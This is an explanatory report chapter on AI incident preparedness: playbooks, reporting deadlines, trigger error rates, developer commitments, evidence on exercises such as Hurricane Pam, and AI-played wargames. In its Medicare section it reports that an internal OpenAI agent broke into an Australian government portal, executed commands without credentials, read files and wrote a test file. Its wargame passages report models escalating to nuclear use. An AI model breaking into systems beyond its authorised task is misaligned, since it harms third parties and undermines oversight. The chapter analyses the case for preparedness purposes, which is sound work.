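In June 2024, the Australian National Audit Office reported that Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, had no time limit for assessing and escalating security incidents. The agency had an incident response plan but no process for testing its procedures. It agreed to all ten recommendations addressed to it, including one to set deadlines for reporting incidents. In September 2026, OpenAI emailed the agency about a break-in by one of its models, and nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agency may have made many of the promised changes by then, but its agreement in 2024 evidently didn't ensure a quick response.

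### Taking one finding through to a change

In RAND Europe's exercises, officials depended on the developer's account of its own model. If the interior ministry had the same problem, its after-action report might recommend "better access to model information", which everyone could agree to without doing anything. The ministry should first restate this as a goal that can be checked, for example that within 24 hours of an alert, a government team will report from its own tests whether a named model can carry out the attack in question. The goal then needs an owner, a deadline, a budget, legal authority and a retest.

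The owner should be one person who controls most of the work. The ministry wants the answer, but the country's AI institute employs the testers, so the institute's head of testing is a better choice than anyone in the ministry. Since the ministry can't give her orders, the prime minister's office has to assign her the job. Australia had trouble assigning an owner. EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), a press release about a study involving 64 experts, quotes the study's lead author as saying that existing regulators could handle AI in medical devices or aviation but that no one was in charge of the broader risks from general-purpose models.

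A deadline should fall while the person who set it is still in office. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, recommend that the President of the European Commission order a preparedness report, ideally finished within six months, and they describe the leader and team it would need. The head of testing might get six months to prepare to test models she can download, and a year for models that require a developer's cooperation. Someone could check after three months whether she has hired anyone.

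Suppose she needs eight testers and some computing time, costing $3 million a year. In the earlier break-even model, with a 1% annual hazard and a $10 billion loss, the team pays for itself if it prevents 3% of the loss. The ministry also has to decide which hours the team will cover. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and each person works perhaps 33 of them after leave and sickness. Having testers on call overnight would be cheaper, but they would take longer to start work.

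The team also needs access to models whose weights aren't public. A developer may refuse to share an unreleased model, or any model with its safeguards off. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) noted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that developers were giving government testers this kind of access only voluntarily. The ministry could sign an access agreement within months, while a law might take years. A plan alone doesn't give the ministry authority to require access. Services Australia's 2022 plans for data breaches at other organisations, for example, state that the agency has no legal power to make those organisations share information (iTnews, *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*). The federal auditor has since recommended that the government consider arrangements for notifying the agency promptly.

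The ministry retests the change by running the exercise again with a different model and different officials. The person playing the developer assures the officials, in good faith but wrongly, that the model can't attack networks. If the institute's team contradicts this within 24 hours, the change has worked in at least one rehearsal. If its report arrives on the third day because nobody could find the access agreement, the ministry has a new finding that needs its own owner.

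### What came of the 2024 proposals

Wasil and colleagues examined how the US government would handle three scenarios: a developer losing control of a model that speeds up AI research, a foreign power stealing a model's weights, and people using an openly released model to make biological weapons. They divided the government's task into detection, escalation and response. Company employees would often see the danger first and might not know whom to tell. Junior officials might not know where to send a warning, and senior officials might not understand why a model that is good at AI research is a security problem. The researchers concentrated on prevention in the theft and open-release scenarios because nobody can recall stolen or published weights.

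They made ten proposals, including regular government interviews with developers' staff, a hotline staffed by people who understand AI, auditors working inside the companies, a dedicated preparedness office, written plans with triggers, and drills. They also wanted to strengthen the reporting duties in President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

That same month, CISA published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, a draft of which companies had tested in the agency's second exercise. It lists what companies should tell the agency about incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI, and explains how the agency will pass the information on. Sharing is voluntary. The playbook would help a hospital's software supplier learn about an attack on another supplier, but it doesn't give anyone the power to restrict a model. In July 2025, the White House's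 AI Action Plan recommended adding AI to the government's wider incident response playbooks.

California has gone further on detection. SB 53, its law on frontier AI, requires the state's emergency services office to set up a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. It also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. This covers part of what Wasil and colleagues wanted from a hotline, but it is limited to one state and does not place government auditors inside the companies.

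### What goes into a playbook

Wasil and colleagues suggest that a plan include simple flowcharts, guidance on the most important actions, and contact details for officials, AI companies and the firms that supply computing power. Governments and developers need different versions of the plan.

| Part of the playbook | Government | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | A number that someone answers day and night, a deputy for every post, and numbers for developers, cloud firms and hospitals | On-call security, legal and research staff, and a contact in each country's cyber agency |
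| Evidence to preserve | Logs and copies of affected systems, taken before repairs begin | The model's version, instructions, actions and written reasoning |
| Power to restrict a model | The law each official can use, and its limits | Who may close an account, cut internet access, withdraw a model or stop training |
| Public messages | Draft instructions for hospitals and the public | Draft notices to victims, customers and regulators |
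| Return to normal | Who ends the emergency, and on what evidence | What the company must fix and explain before restoring access |

Contacts go out of date fastest, and the ministry can test them cheaply by ringing every number once a month, including at night.

Reinstalling a server may restore a service but erase the evidence of what an agent did there. Investigators also need old logs, because a developer may not report an intrusion for months. In 2024, the Australian auditors found that Services Australia had no process for retrieving and analysing archived data from its security monitoring system.

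Both playbooks should also specify a single time zone. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare website on 18 June 2026 UTC, which was early on 19 June in Canberra. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency after agent* counts 84 days until the notification on 10 September, but in Australian time it was 83. The extra day makes little difference to the argument about delay, but an investigator comparing two companies' logs could miss the intrusion if one set of timestamps were off by ten hours.

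Restrictions on a model should be graduated, with more severe ones requiring more senior approval. A developer might let any on-call engineer cut an agent's internet access for twelve hours, but require an executive's approval to withdraw the model from paying customers. Governments also have to identify a legal basis for each step. In their loss-of-control scenario, Wasil and colleagues want the government to halt the model's development, secure its weights and gather experts within 48 hours. A playbook with that instruction should name the statute that permits it, because officials may otherwise spend most of the 48 hours getting legal advice.

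Disagreements about publicity are also easier to settle before an incident. Information Age reported that emails and text messages later tabled in the Australian parliament show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready. A developer and a government could agree that either may publish 72 hours after the first warning, unless both agree to wait longer. The government would have time to warn other agencies with the same flaw, and neither side could delay the news indefinitely on its own.

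Returning to normal may require replacing a system rather than restoring it. The Australian government closed the breached website and moved its data to more secure systems, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). Before a model returns to use, the developer should meet the same conditions as for restarting an evaluation, and the model should pass a repeat test run by someone who didn't do the repair. Emergency restrictions should lapse on a stated date unless an official renews them, because officials might otherwise neglect to lift them.

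### Drills and reporting duties

Developers have promised drills, but their promises have changed with their policies. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, recommended safety drills at least once a year. The April 2025 version concentrates on capability thresholds and safeguards. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised exercises for incidents such as a security breach involving model weights or a severe jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). A ministry relying on such a promise should ask when the last drill took place, who took part and what went wrong.

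Laws and official codes have dealt mainly with reporting.

| Rule | What it covers | Deadline for telling the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| The EU's Code of Practice | Serious incidents involving a model | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

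SB 53 also requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Under all three regimes, companies largely decide for themselves whether to rehearse. A company could therefore have an excellent reporting form even if its on-call engineer has never practised shutting down a model.

The definitions matter as much as the deadlines. Under SB 53, critical safety incidents include loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent breaking into a government website and reading harmless files would probably not qualify, although the same behaviour might do much more damage on another website.

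### The Medicare portal as a test of notification

In June 2026, OpenAI gave a research task about medical spending to an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models. According to Information Age's timeline, which is based on the tabled documents, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that researchers use for aggregate figures. It found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

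| Event | Date in Australia, 2026 | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff notice the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office and national cyber officials know | About 19 September | 92 |

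The longest delay came before anyone noticed the breach. OpenAI found it only by looking back through billions of evaluation and training runs, and the government's own systems hadn't detected it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would examine that failure too, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the agency. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. A developer needs some time to confirm that its agent was responsible. But the email offered the agency a technical briefing anyway, and OpenAI could have offered one in August.

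OpenAI also chose a poor route, emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public, which attracted hoaxes and which staff checked once a day. Checking the inbox every hour would have saved about a day and a half. But after noticing the email, the agency took four days to confirm the vulnerability, and about four more passed before the prime minister's office knew.

A better rule would have staff pass on a warning before it is confirmed. If a message claims that a developer's own agent has entered a government system, staff should ring the developer on a number they already have and alert the national cyber agency within the hour, marking the report as unconfirmed. The prime minister need not hear about every unconfirmed message. Ministers described the impact of this breach as relatively minor, and colleagues would soon stop paying attention to an agency that treated every minor breach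 as a national emergency.

The reporting laws would have helped less than their deadlines suggest. If the clock had started on 12 August, a report would have been due 26 days before the actual email under New York's 72-hour deadline, 24 days before it under the Code's five-day deadline, and 14 days before it under California's 15-day deadline. But California's reports go to a Californian office and the Code's to European authorities, so neither rule would itself have required OpenAI to tell Canberra. A deadline that starts with discovery also would not have shortened the first 54 days. It may even discourage a developer from searching its old records, since finding a breach would start the clock. A government that wants early warnings therefore has to require monitoring as well as reporting, and start the clock when a developer has good reason to suspect a breach.

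Voluntary rules have their own delays. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment* reports that OpenAI acknowledged on X that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents. OpenAI published a framework on 16 September with six reports of misbehaving models, but the Medicare case wasn't among them. Under the framework, incidents that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", with an initial public notice as soon as possible. There are good reasons to delay publication while a victim repairs a flaw, but those reasons don't apply to telling the victim.

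In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the case. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes plans for a safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly" or refusing independent checks of their models. The regulator would be responsible for enforcing these requirements, with authority from laws planned for 2027. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* reports that one recommendation was to consider mandatory notification within specified timeframes, which are still to be chosen. The Australian Computer Society asked where the people to test models and investigate incidents would come from. The full review is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether it proposed a retest.

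A sensible retest would be to send the agency a realistic notification at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, the time OpenAI's email arrived, and measure how long it takes to reach someone who can close a website. As is usual, a few senior staff would be warned and the message would be labelled as an exercise.

### How often a trigger should be wrong

Officials in the European exercises had no agreed point at which ordinary cybercrime became a national crisis. A trigger would define that point. It should specify what observation activates it, who checks that observation, what happens next and who has the authority to act. Some triggers can be based on signposts, such as the answers to forecasting questions.

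Suppose hospitals normally suffer three attacks a month and the ministry wants to call a meeting when the number is unusually high. If attacks arrive independently at that average rate, about 3.4% of months will have seven or more by chance, and about 1.2% will have eight or more. The chance of at least one false alarm in a quarter is therefore about 10% with a threshold of seven and about 3.5% with a threshold of eight. Real attacks tend to cluster, because one gang may use the same flaw against several hospitals, so false alarms would probably be more common than these figures suggest.

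How much to trust an alarm also depends on how rare crises are. Suppose a crisis begins in 2% of quarters, and a trigger catches 80% of crises but also goes off in 5% of quiet quarters. The chance that an alarm is real is

(0.02 × 0.80) ÷ (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.016 ÷ 0.065, or about 25%.

In 1,000 quarters (for example, fifty governments over five years), there would be 20 crises. The trigger would catch 16 of them and produce 49 false alarms. Three in four alarms would be false, even though the trigger is wrong in only one in twenty quarters without a crisis. If crises began in only 0.5% of quarters, about one alarm in 14 would be real.

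The first response should therefore be cheap and easy to reverse. If withdrawing a widely used model would cost $100 million and save $300 million in a real crisis, the expected saving after one alarm is only about $74 million, so the ministry shouldn't withdraw the model yet. A meeting and a few hours of testing might cost $50,000, which would be worth paying even if they saved only $1 million in a real crisis.

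The ministry can then look for a second sign. Suppose the institute's test confirms 90% of real crises and wrongly confirms 10% of false alarms. If the test confirms the alarm, the chance of a real crisis is about 75%. Withdrawing the model would then have an expected saving of about $224 million, well above its cost. Alternatively, the ministry could use a single, stricter trigger that catches only 60% of crises and goes off in 1% of quiet quarters.

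| Results over 1,000 quarters | Crises caught, out of 20 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Stricter trigger | 12 | 10 | 55% |
| Original trigger, then a test | 14 | 5 | 75% |

The two-stage version looks best in the table, but it doesn't protect anyone if the test takes two days and the attack is over in one. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, the Australian government has told its agencies that frontier AI is shortening attacks from days to hours. For attacks this fast, responders may need authority to impose a short restriction after the first alarm, such as a one-hour block on suspicious accounts, while the test runs.

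The calculation also assumes that the test's mistakes are unrelated to the trigger's. If the alarm came from a developer's monitoring and the institute asks the developer to look at the same records again, the second check adds little evidence. Unusual traffic on a hospital's network might be an independent sign. OpenAI's guidance, *Misalignment monitoring*, describes a flag as a reason for review and warns that its monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate activity.

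The original trigger catches four more crises than the stricter one but raises about 39 more false alarms. At $50,000 per false alarm, the extra alarms cost about $2 million, so the original trigger is better if catching each extra crisis early saves more than about $490,000. If every alarm led straight to a $100 million restriction, catching each one early would have to save nearly $1 billion, so a ministry can afford a sensitive trigger only if the first step it sets off is inexpensive.

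A ministry will not learn these rates from its own experience, because a crisis in 2% of quarters means about one every twelve and a half years. It can estimate the false-alarm rate more easily, by running the trigger on several years of old records or by switching it on for a year before attaching any action to it. The 80% will remain closer to a guess, which is another reason not to let a single trigger set off anything drastic, and not to treat the lack of an alarm as proof that nothing is wrong.

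### If-then commitments

Developers use triggers for decisions about their own models. In an if-then commitment, a company might promise that if a model can carry out certain cyberattacks, it won't release the model without specified safeguards. Wasil and colleagues wanted governments to identify similar "red-lines" for their emergency plans. Triggers let people settle the response without agreeing on when it will be needed, and before a finished model and a launch plan make delay expensive.

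But the company that makes the promise may be able to change it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions limit the exception, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers reporting flaws in other organisations' software, is looser still. OpenAI reserves the right to change or deviate from that policy and says that nobody should rely on it.

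A company can also use its freedom to become stricter. According to passages quoted by the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI said in August 2026 that signs from upcoming models showed it needed to go beyond its existing framework, and it paused training of its Astra model for two weeks. A commitment that forbade every change would have made such a response harder. A company may also have good reason to replace an outdated test that no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones.

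Law can make a rewrite more visible and harder to carry out. SB 53 penalises large developers that fail to follow their published frameworks, and if they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer can therefore still weaken a commitment before a model reaches the threshold, if it explains the change and meets the law's other requirements.

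A contract with the interior ministry could go further by requiring the developer to restrict public access to a model within 24 hours if the government's institute finds that it completes more than half of an agreed set of network attacks. The developer could tighten the rule immediately but would have to give 90 days' notice before weakening it, and no weaker rule could apply to a model already in testing. The institute, which doesn't profit from the model's release, would run the test. The developer could still end the contract, so the ministry would need either leverage, such as government business the developer wanted to keep, or a law that applied without the developer's consent.

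## Checking whether exercises improve the response

The interior ministry could hold an exercise every year, change its plans after each one, and still be no better at handling a crisis. To know whether it had improved, it would have to measure how well its staff respond. Most organisations measure something easier, such as whether the players found the exercise useful.

### Five kinds of evidence

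The table ranks five kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest, using the ministry's target of warning 300 hospitals within an hour.

| Evidence | Example | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 90% of players feel better prepared | People can enjoy an exercise and learn nothing |
| Learning | More players know who may send the warning | They may forget or change jobs |
| Changed plans | The ministry buys a warning system that doesn't rely on hospitals' email | Night staff may not know how to use it |
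| A later drill | An unannounced warning reaches 270 hospitals in an hour, up from 140 | The drill may be easier than an attack |
| A real crisis | The ministry warns 280 hospitals during an attack | Nobody knows how the same attack would have gone without the exercise |

An official's opinion that an exercise helped during a real epidemic is weaker evidence than a timed drill, even though the drill is not a real crisis.

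### What reviews of exercises have found

Most of the published research is about health emergencies, and most of it provides the weaker kinds of evidence. After a pandemic exercise described in *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*, more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* mentions a study that went further, testing participants' knowledge before and after training and observing their skills during the exercise. The study found that participants had improved, but it did not show whether the improvement lasted until an emergency.

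In *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, countries that had taken part in joint exercises reported that the exercises improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic. This evidence is self-reported and comes from governments that had chosen to take part. The ministry would hold an exercise mainly to identify key gaps, but participants rated the joint exercises lowest for that.

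Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, looked for research on how to improve such exercises and found 15 studies, ten of which each described a single exercise. In many cases, the people who designed the exercise also drew the lessons from it. Only six studies gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria. Chambers and colleagues left out studies that reported an exercise's results without discussing its design, so their review doesn't cover all the evidence that exercises work. But they also say researchers have done little work on how exercises affect performance in real emergencies.

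*Developing and psychometric testing of the evaluation tool for disaster exercises* describes another search, which narrowed 5,578 records to ten papers that evaluated health exercises. The United States has spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002, but the evidence that its response has improved is mostly anecdotal, according to *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*. Large emergencies are too rare for researchers to learn much by comparing them statistically.

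Vykopal and colleagues' review of 14 papers on computing and cybersecurity exercises dealt mainly with how to run the exercises, so it doesn't show whether they improve the response.

A ministry could produce better evidence itself. Suppose it has 20 regional health offices and can run exercises for only ten this year. It could choose the ten at random, then send all 20 the same unannounced warning six months later. If the trained offices typically reach their hospitals in 35 minutes and the others in 60, the exercises probably caused the difference. With only ten offices in each group, the test could miss a small improvement, but it would cost little more than the exercises the ministry already planned to hold.

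### Experiments on scenario planning

In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) searched the literature and found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning changes decisions, all with students. In the two that measured confidence, business students became less certain of their forecasts after using scenarios, while psychology students became more confident than a control group.

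The third study, *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013), tested 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced the framing bias, a tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that decision quality was self-reported.

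Phadnis and colleagues studied experts instead, in three workshops at American transport agencies. The experts judged investments such as highways, rail lines and ports over the next 30 years, before and after using scenarios. They changed their advice or their confidence in it for 55% of 343 judgements in one workshop and about 70% of 285 in another. Their overall confidence barely changed. They became more favourable to an investment if it did well in the scenario they had been assigned, and after seeing several scenarios they preferred more flexible options.

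The workshops had no control group because the agencies were using them for real planning, so a day of talking to other experts might have changed some of these judgements even without the scenarios. Nobody can yet say whether the new judgements were better, because the 30 years have not passed. The results suggest that whoever chooses the scenario can influence the advice, which is a reason to show each expert more than one.

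A laboratory study, *Overcoming strategic persistence*, came closer to measuring performance. Players in a business simulation had to change strategy to succeed, and those who analysed several scenarios were more likely to do so. The effect depended on the players' earlier performance. Scenario analysis might similarly help an interior ministry when its usual response stops working, but officials in a crisis have less time and more to lose than the players did.

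### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004, about 300 officials and experts met in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, for an eight-day exercise about a fictional hurricane called Pam. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006), the record of a hearing on the exercise by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, allows an unusually detailed comparison of the exercise with the real disaster.

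Louisiana had wanted such an exercise since 1998, when Hurricane Georges narrowly missed New Orleans. It asked FEMA for help in August 2000. FEMA's new director visited the city in the spring of 2001 and was surprised to find no federal plan for a catastrophic hurricane there, according to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate's later report. FEMA hired a contractor that August, but the attacks of September 11 delayed the work, and in January 2002 the agency said it had no more money for it. Funding came in March 2004. The organisers had 53 days to prepare an exercise that would normally take six months to a year, because they wanted to finish before the worst of the hurricane season.

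Madhu Beriwal, whose company designed the scenario for FEMA, compared its predictions with what was known about Katrina by January 2006.

| | Predicted for Pam | Katrina |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 20 inches | 18 inches |
| People made homeless | 1.1 million | About 1 million |
| People without electricity | 786,000 | 881,000 |
| Refineries shut down | 9 | 7 |
| Debris | 12.5 million tons | 22 million tons |
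| People who left before the storm | 36% | 80–90% (not yet validated) |
| Deaths in Louisiana | 61,290 | 1,100 known, 3,000–4,000 people missing |

Most of these predictions were close. This shows that the designers understood hurricanes, but it isn't evidence that officials became better at responding to one.

The large gap in deaths has at least two causes besides the exercise. Pam hit New Orleans directly, while Katrina passed about 15 miles to the east, and far more people evacuated than the designers expected. Beriwal gave most of the credit for the evacuation to weather forecasters and the media, and a small part to officials alarmed by Pam's casualty figures. Jesse St. Amant, who ran emergency planning in one of the affected parishes, also thought the exercise had helped get people out. Both had worked on the exercise, and neither could know how many people would have left without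 it.

Participants in Pam devised a rescue method in which some crews would carry people from flooded areas to the water's edge and others would take them to shelters or medical care. Beriwal estimated that between 60,000 and 100,000 people were moved this way during Katrina. The exercise had called for three temporary medical staging areas, and three operated during Katrina. The Louisiana National Guard used lessons from Pam about distributing food and water. The state also reorganised its emergency plan to match the federal one, so that each state agency had a clear federal counterpart.

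Beriwal said that, by her own unscientific count, responders used about 75% of the new ideas from Pam. She added that the president, the media and the public still judged the results unacceptable.

The exercise's organisers largely left out evacuation before the storm, and assumed that water would flow over the levees without breaking them. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reports that Senator Susan Collins, who chaired the hearing, blamed funding cuts for both omissions. Beriwal had not objected to leaving out evacuation, because earlier exercises in the region had concentrated on it. But according to a New Orleans planning document, more than 57,000 households had no access to a car. St. Amant said federal agencies in the exercise knew that the region could not move such people by itself. Wayne Fairley of FEMA said the agency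 had relied on state law, which made evacuation a state and local job.

Follow-up work was also late. FEMA and the state postponed a session planned for September 2004, and did not hold the workshop on transport and supply distribution until late July 2005, a month before Katrina. The Senate's report, *Hurricane Katrina*, concluded that Louisiana should have thought harder about how to fill the gaps in federal funding.

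Senior decision-makers had mostly stayed away. Mark Wallace, who helped design Pam, told the committee's investigators that if FEMA's director, the governor and the mayor of New Orleans had taken part, they could have reached binding agreements. Michael Brown, FEMA's director at the time of Katrina, told reporters he was "almost sure" the results had not gone to the White House (Sun Journal, 2005).

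Two days before Katrina struck, FEMA warned in a briefing that its effects would exceed those projected in the Pam exercise. A Homeland Security report that mentioned levee breaches reached the White House Situation Room at 1.47 a.m. on 29 August, hours before landfall. Three days later, President Bush said he didn't think anyone had anticipated the breach. Someone still has to pass the warnings from an exercise on to people who didn't attend.

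Pam had no formal evaluation because its purpose was to write a plan, not test one. Sean Fontenot, who had led the state's planning, hoped for a plan that was 70% complete and considered the exercise very successful. The exercise prepared people for nearly the right disaster, unlike Exercise Cygnus, which rehearsed for influenza before a coronavirus arrived. Pam produced some useful procedures and an unfinished plan. Louisiana would have had to try the procedures in a drill to find out whether they worked, for example by timing how long it took to find buses and drivers for people without cars.

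### What repeated runs can prove

When all four groups in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted to shut down infected machines, the agreement looked impressive. Suppose, though, that only 47% of all similar groups would make that choice. The chance that four groups in a row would make it is 0.47⁴, or about 5%. Four out of four is therefore consistent with a true frequency as low as 47%, at one-sided 95% confidence. If all n groups agree, the lower limit is

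p = 0.05^(1/n).

| Independent runs, all with the same decision | Lowest true frequency at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

One disagreement makes a large difference when there are few runs. If three of four groups make the same decision, the lower limit falls to about 25%.

Small numbers also make it hard to compare two versions of an exercise. Suppose RAND gives four groups a playbook and four others none, and checks whether each group can agree on which data centres to isolate. If three groups with the playbook agree and only one without it does, a result at least that favourable would occur about 24% of the time even if the playbook were useless. If all four groups with the playbook agree and none of the others do, the figure is about 1.4%.

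These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the groups are a random sample of the people who would respond. RAND's players were not a random sample of ministers. Many worked at RAND or had worked in the same government, so they may have learned the same way of thinking about a crisis. The 47% therefore applies only to groups recruited in the same way.

The result is also limited because all four groups played the same script. They provide four observations of how groups behave but only one of how scripts affect them. If the story had begun with a power cut instead of deadly self-driving cars, perhaps none of the groups would have wanted a shutdown, and running the original story another 25 times would not reveal this. A ministry with eight sessions might learn more by running four different stories twice each than by running one story eight times, unless it needed a precise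 answer about that one story.

Even a precise answer would describe what people do in a game, and Green's role-players often failed to match the real decision.

### AI players

Exercises with human players take a lot of time and people. At the rate RAND held its Infinite Potential sessions, 29 runs of one scenario would take more than half a year. Large military games need far more people. The US Naval War College's Global 21 involved over 700 participants for nine 20-hour days, according to Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk. They also found that the AI tools available to them could not yet handle the complexity of the data.

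AI models can play many more games than people can. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, built a system in which models play the participants and decide the results of their moves. It completed a tabletop exercise about an AI incident in less than a minute, compared with 20 minutes or more for a small group of people. It is much less certain that the models behave as people would.

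In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, each player forecast the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

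Claude reached tactical nuclear use or a higher level of escalation in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war was rare, and two of the three cases occurred because the simulation randomly made the model's chosen move more extreme.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all eight with one. By the formula above, eight out of eight is consistent with a true frequency as low as 69%, still far above 17%. Payne cautions that the deadlines appeared only in particular scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may have contributed. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) adds that the scenarios were extreme and the models were not the companies' best.

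An essay in War on the Rocks describes a contrary result from a game in which AI models played two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-running border dispute. In the first version, the models set their own goals and avoided war, although they held nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war. In the third, Red was told to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were used.

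The essay therefore suggests that escalation depends on the game's objectives, not on the models' general disposition. Other analysts blame training data, which may contain far more writing about coercion and deterrence than about countries backing down. The essay acknowledges that three versions with "just a few runs each" can't settle which explanation is right. Its players could also propose any move, while Payne's had to choose from a menu, and either difference might explain the results.

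Hogan and Brennen's larger set of runs somewhat supports the idea that objectives matter. Their players faced a crisis between two fictional countries and could also propose any move. When both leaders had instructions to avoid war at all costs, armed conflict broke out in one of 20 runs. When both had instructions to pursue their national aims even if that meant war, armed conflict broke out in 14 of 20. A menu of moves can't explain the difference, since the players had none in either case. But the second set of instructions came close to telling the models to fight, and Hogan and Brennen warn against relying much on the exact frequencies.

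A better test would vary one thing at a time. Researchers could run the same crisis with and without an assigned objective, and with and without a menu, which makes four versions. Thirty runs of each version with each of five models would take 600 games, which is feasible only with software.

More runs would not make the models behave more like officials. If a model chooses to retaliate 90% of the time and real ministers would do so 40% of the time, 1,000 runs will measure the model's rate to within about two percentage points, but the estimate for ministers will still be off by 50 points. To detect such an error, researchers have to give people and models the same scenario and compare their decisions. Payne cites an earlier comparison of this kind that used a crisis between the United States and China, and the models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

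The interior ministry could still test a script with AI players before its officials see it. A hundred quick runs might reveal that one inject makes no sense, or that players can end the crisis in the first five minutes. AI players are also more informative when the opponent in the story is an AI agent, as in Robot Insurgency, because the model then doesn't have to imitate a person. But the 2026 testing incidents showed that an agent's behaviour can depend on details of its environment that nobody thought to put in the script.

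### A checklist

An exercise can be well attended and realistic and still be only a performance. Organisers can use these questions to tell the difference.

- **Could the organisation fail?** Before the exercise, someone should write down a result that would count as failure, such as fewer than 250 hospitals warned within an hour.
- **Who measured the result?** At least one observer should have had no part in designing the exercise and should record times and decisions as well as opinions.
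- **Did the players discover anything that wasn't in the script?** If every finding repeats a problem the organisers wrote into the story, the exercise has mostly confirmed what they already believed.
- **What did the organisers leave out?** If they drop evacuation to save money, as in Hurricane Pam, they should name someone to deal with it separately and set a date.
- **Will the findings reach the people who can act on them?** Those who control the budget and the legal powers should attend, or agree beforehand to answer each recommendation by a fixed date.
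- **Has anyone tested the changes?** A later drill should use a different story and, if possible, different staff, without warning most of them.
- **Is the claim no larger than the evidence?** "All four groups wanted a shutdown" is a fact about four groups, and the report should also say who was in them and what the script had told them.

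## When those preparing also set the pace of AI

Even a well-designed earthquake exercise doesn't change when the fault will slip. But a frontier AI developer rehearsing for the theft of its model also decides how soon to train the next one, who may use it and how closely to guard the weights, and these decisions affect how likely a shock is. The risk is endogenous, meaning that its size or timing depends on the actions of the people preparing for it.

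How much this matters depends on who is preparing. A hospital that buys a backup system has no noticeable effect on the pace of AI. The interior ministry of a small country with no frontier developer can treat the hazard rate as fixed, as the break-even model did, with little error. The American government and the few companies that train the most capable models can't, because their own decisions may change that rate.

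### Forecasts that change their outcome

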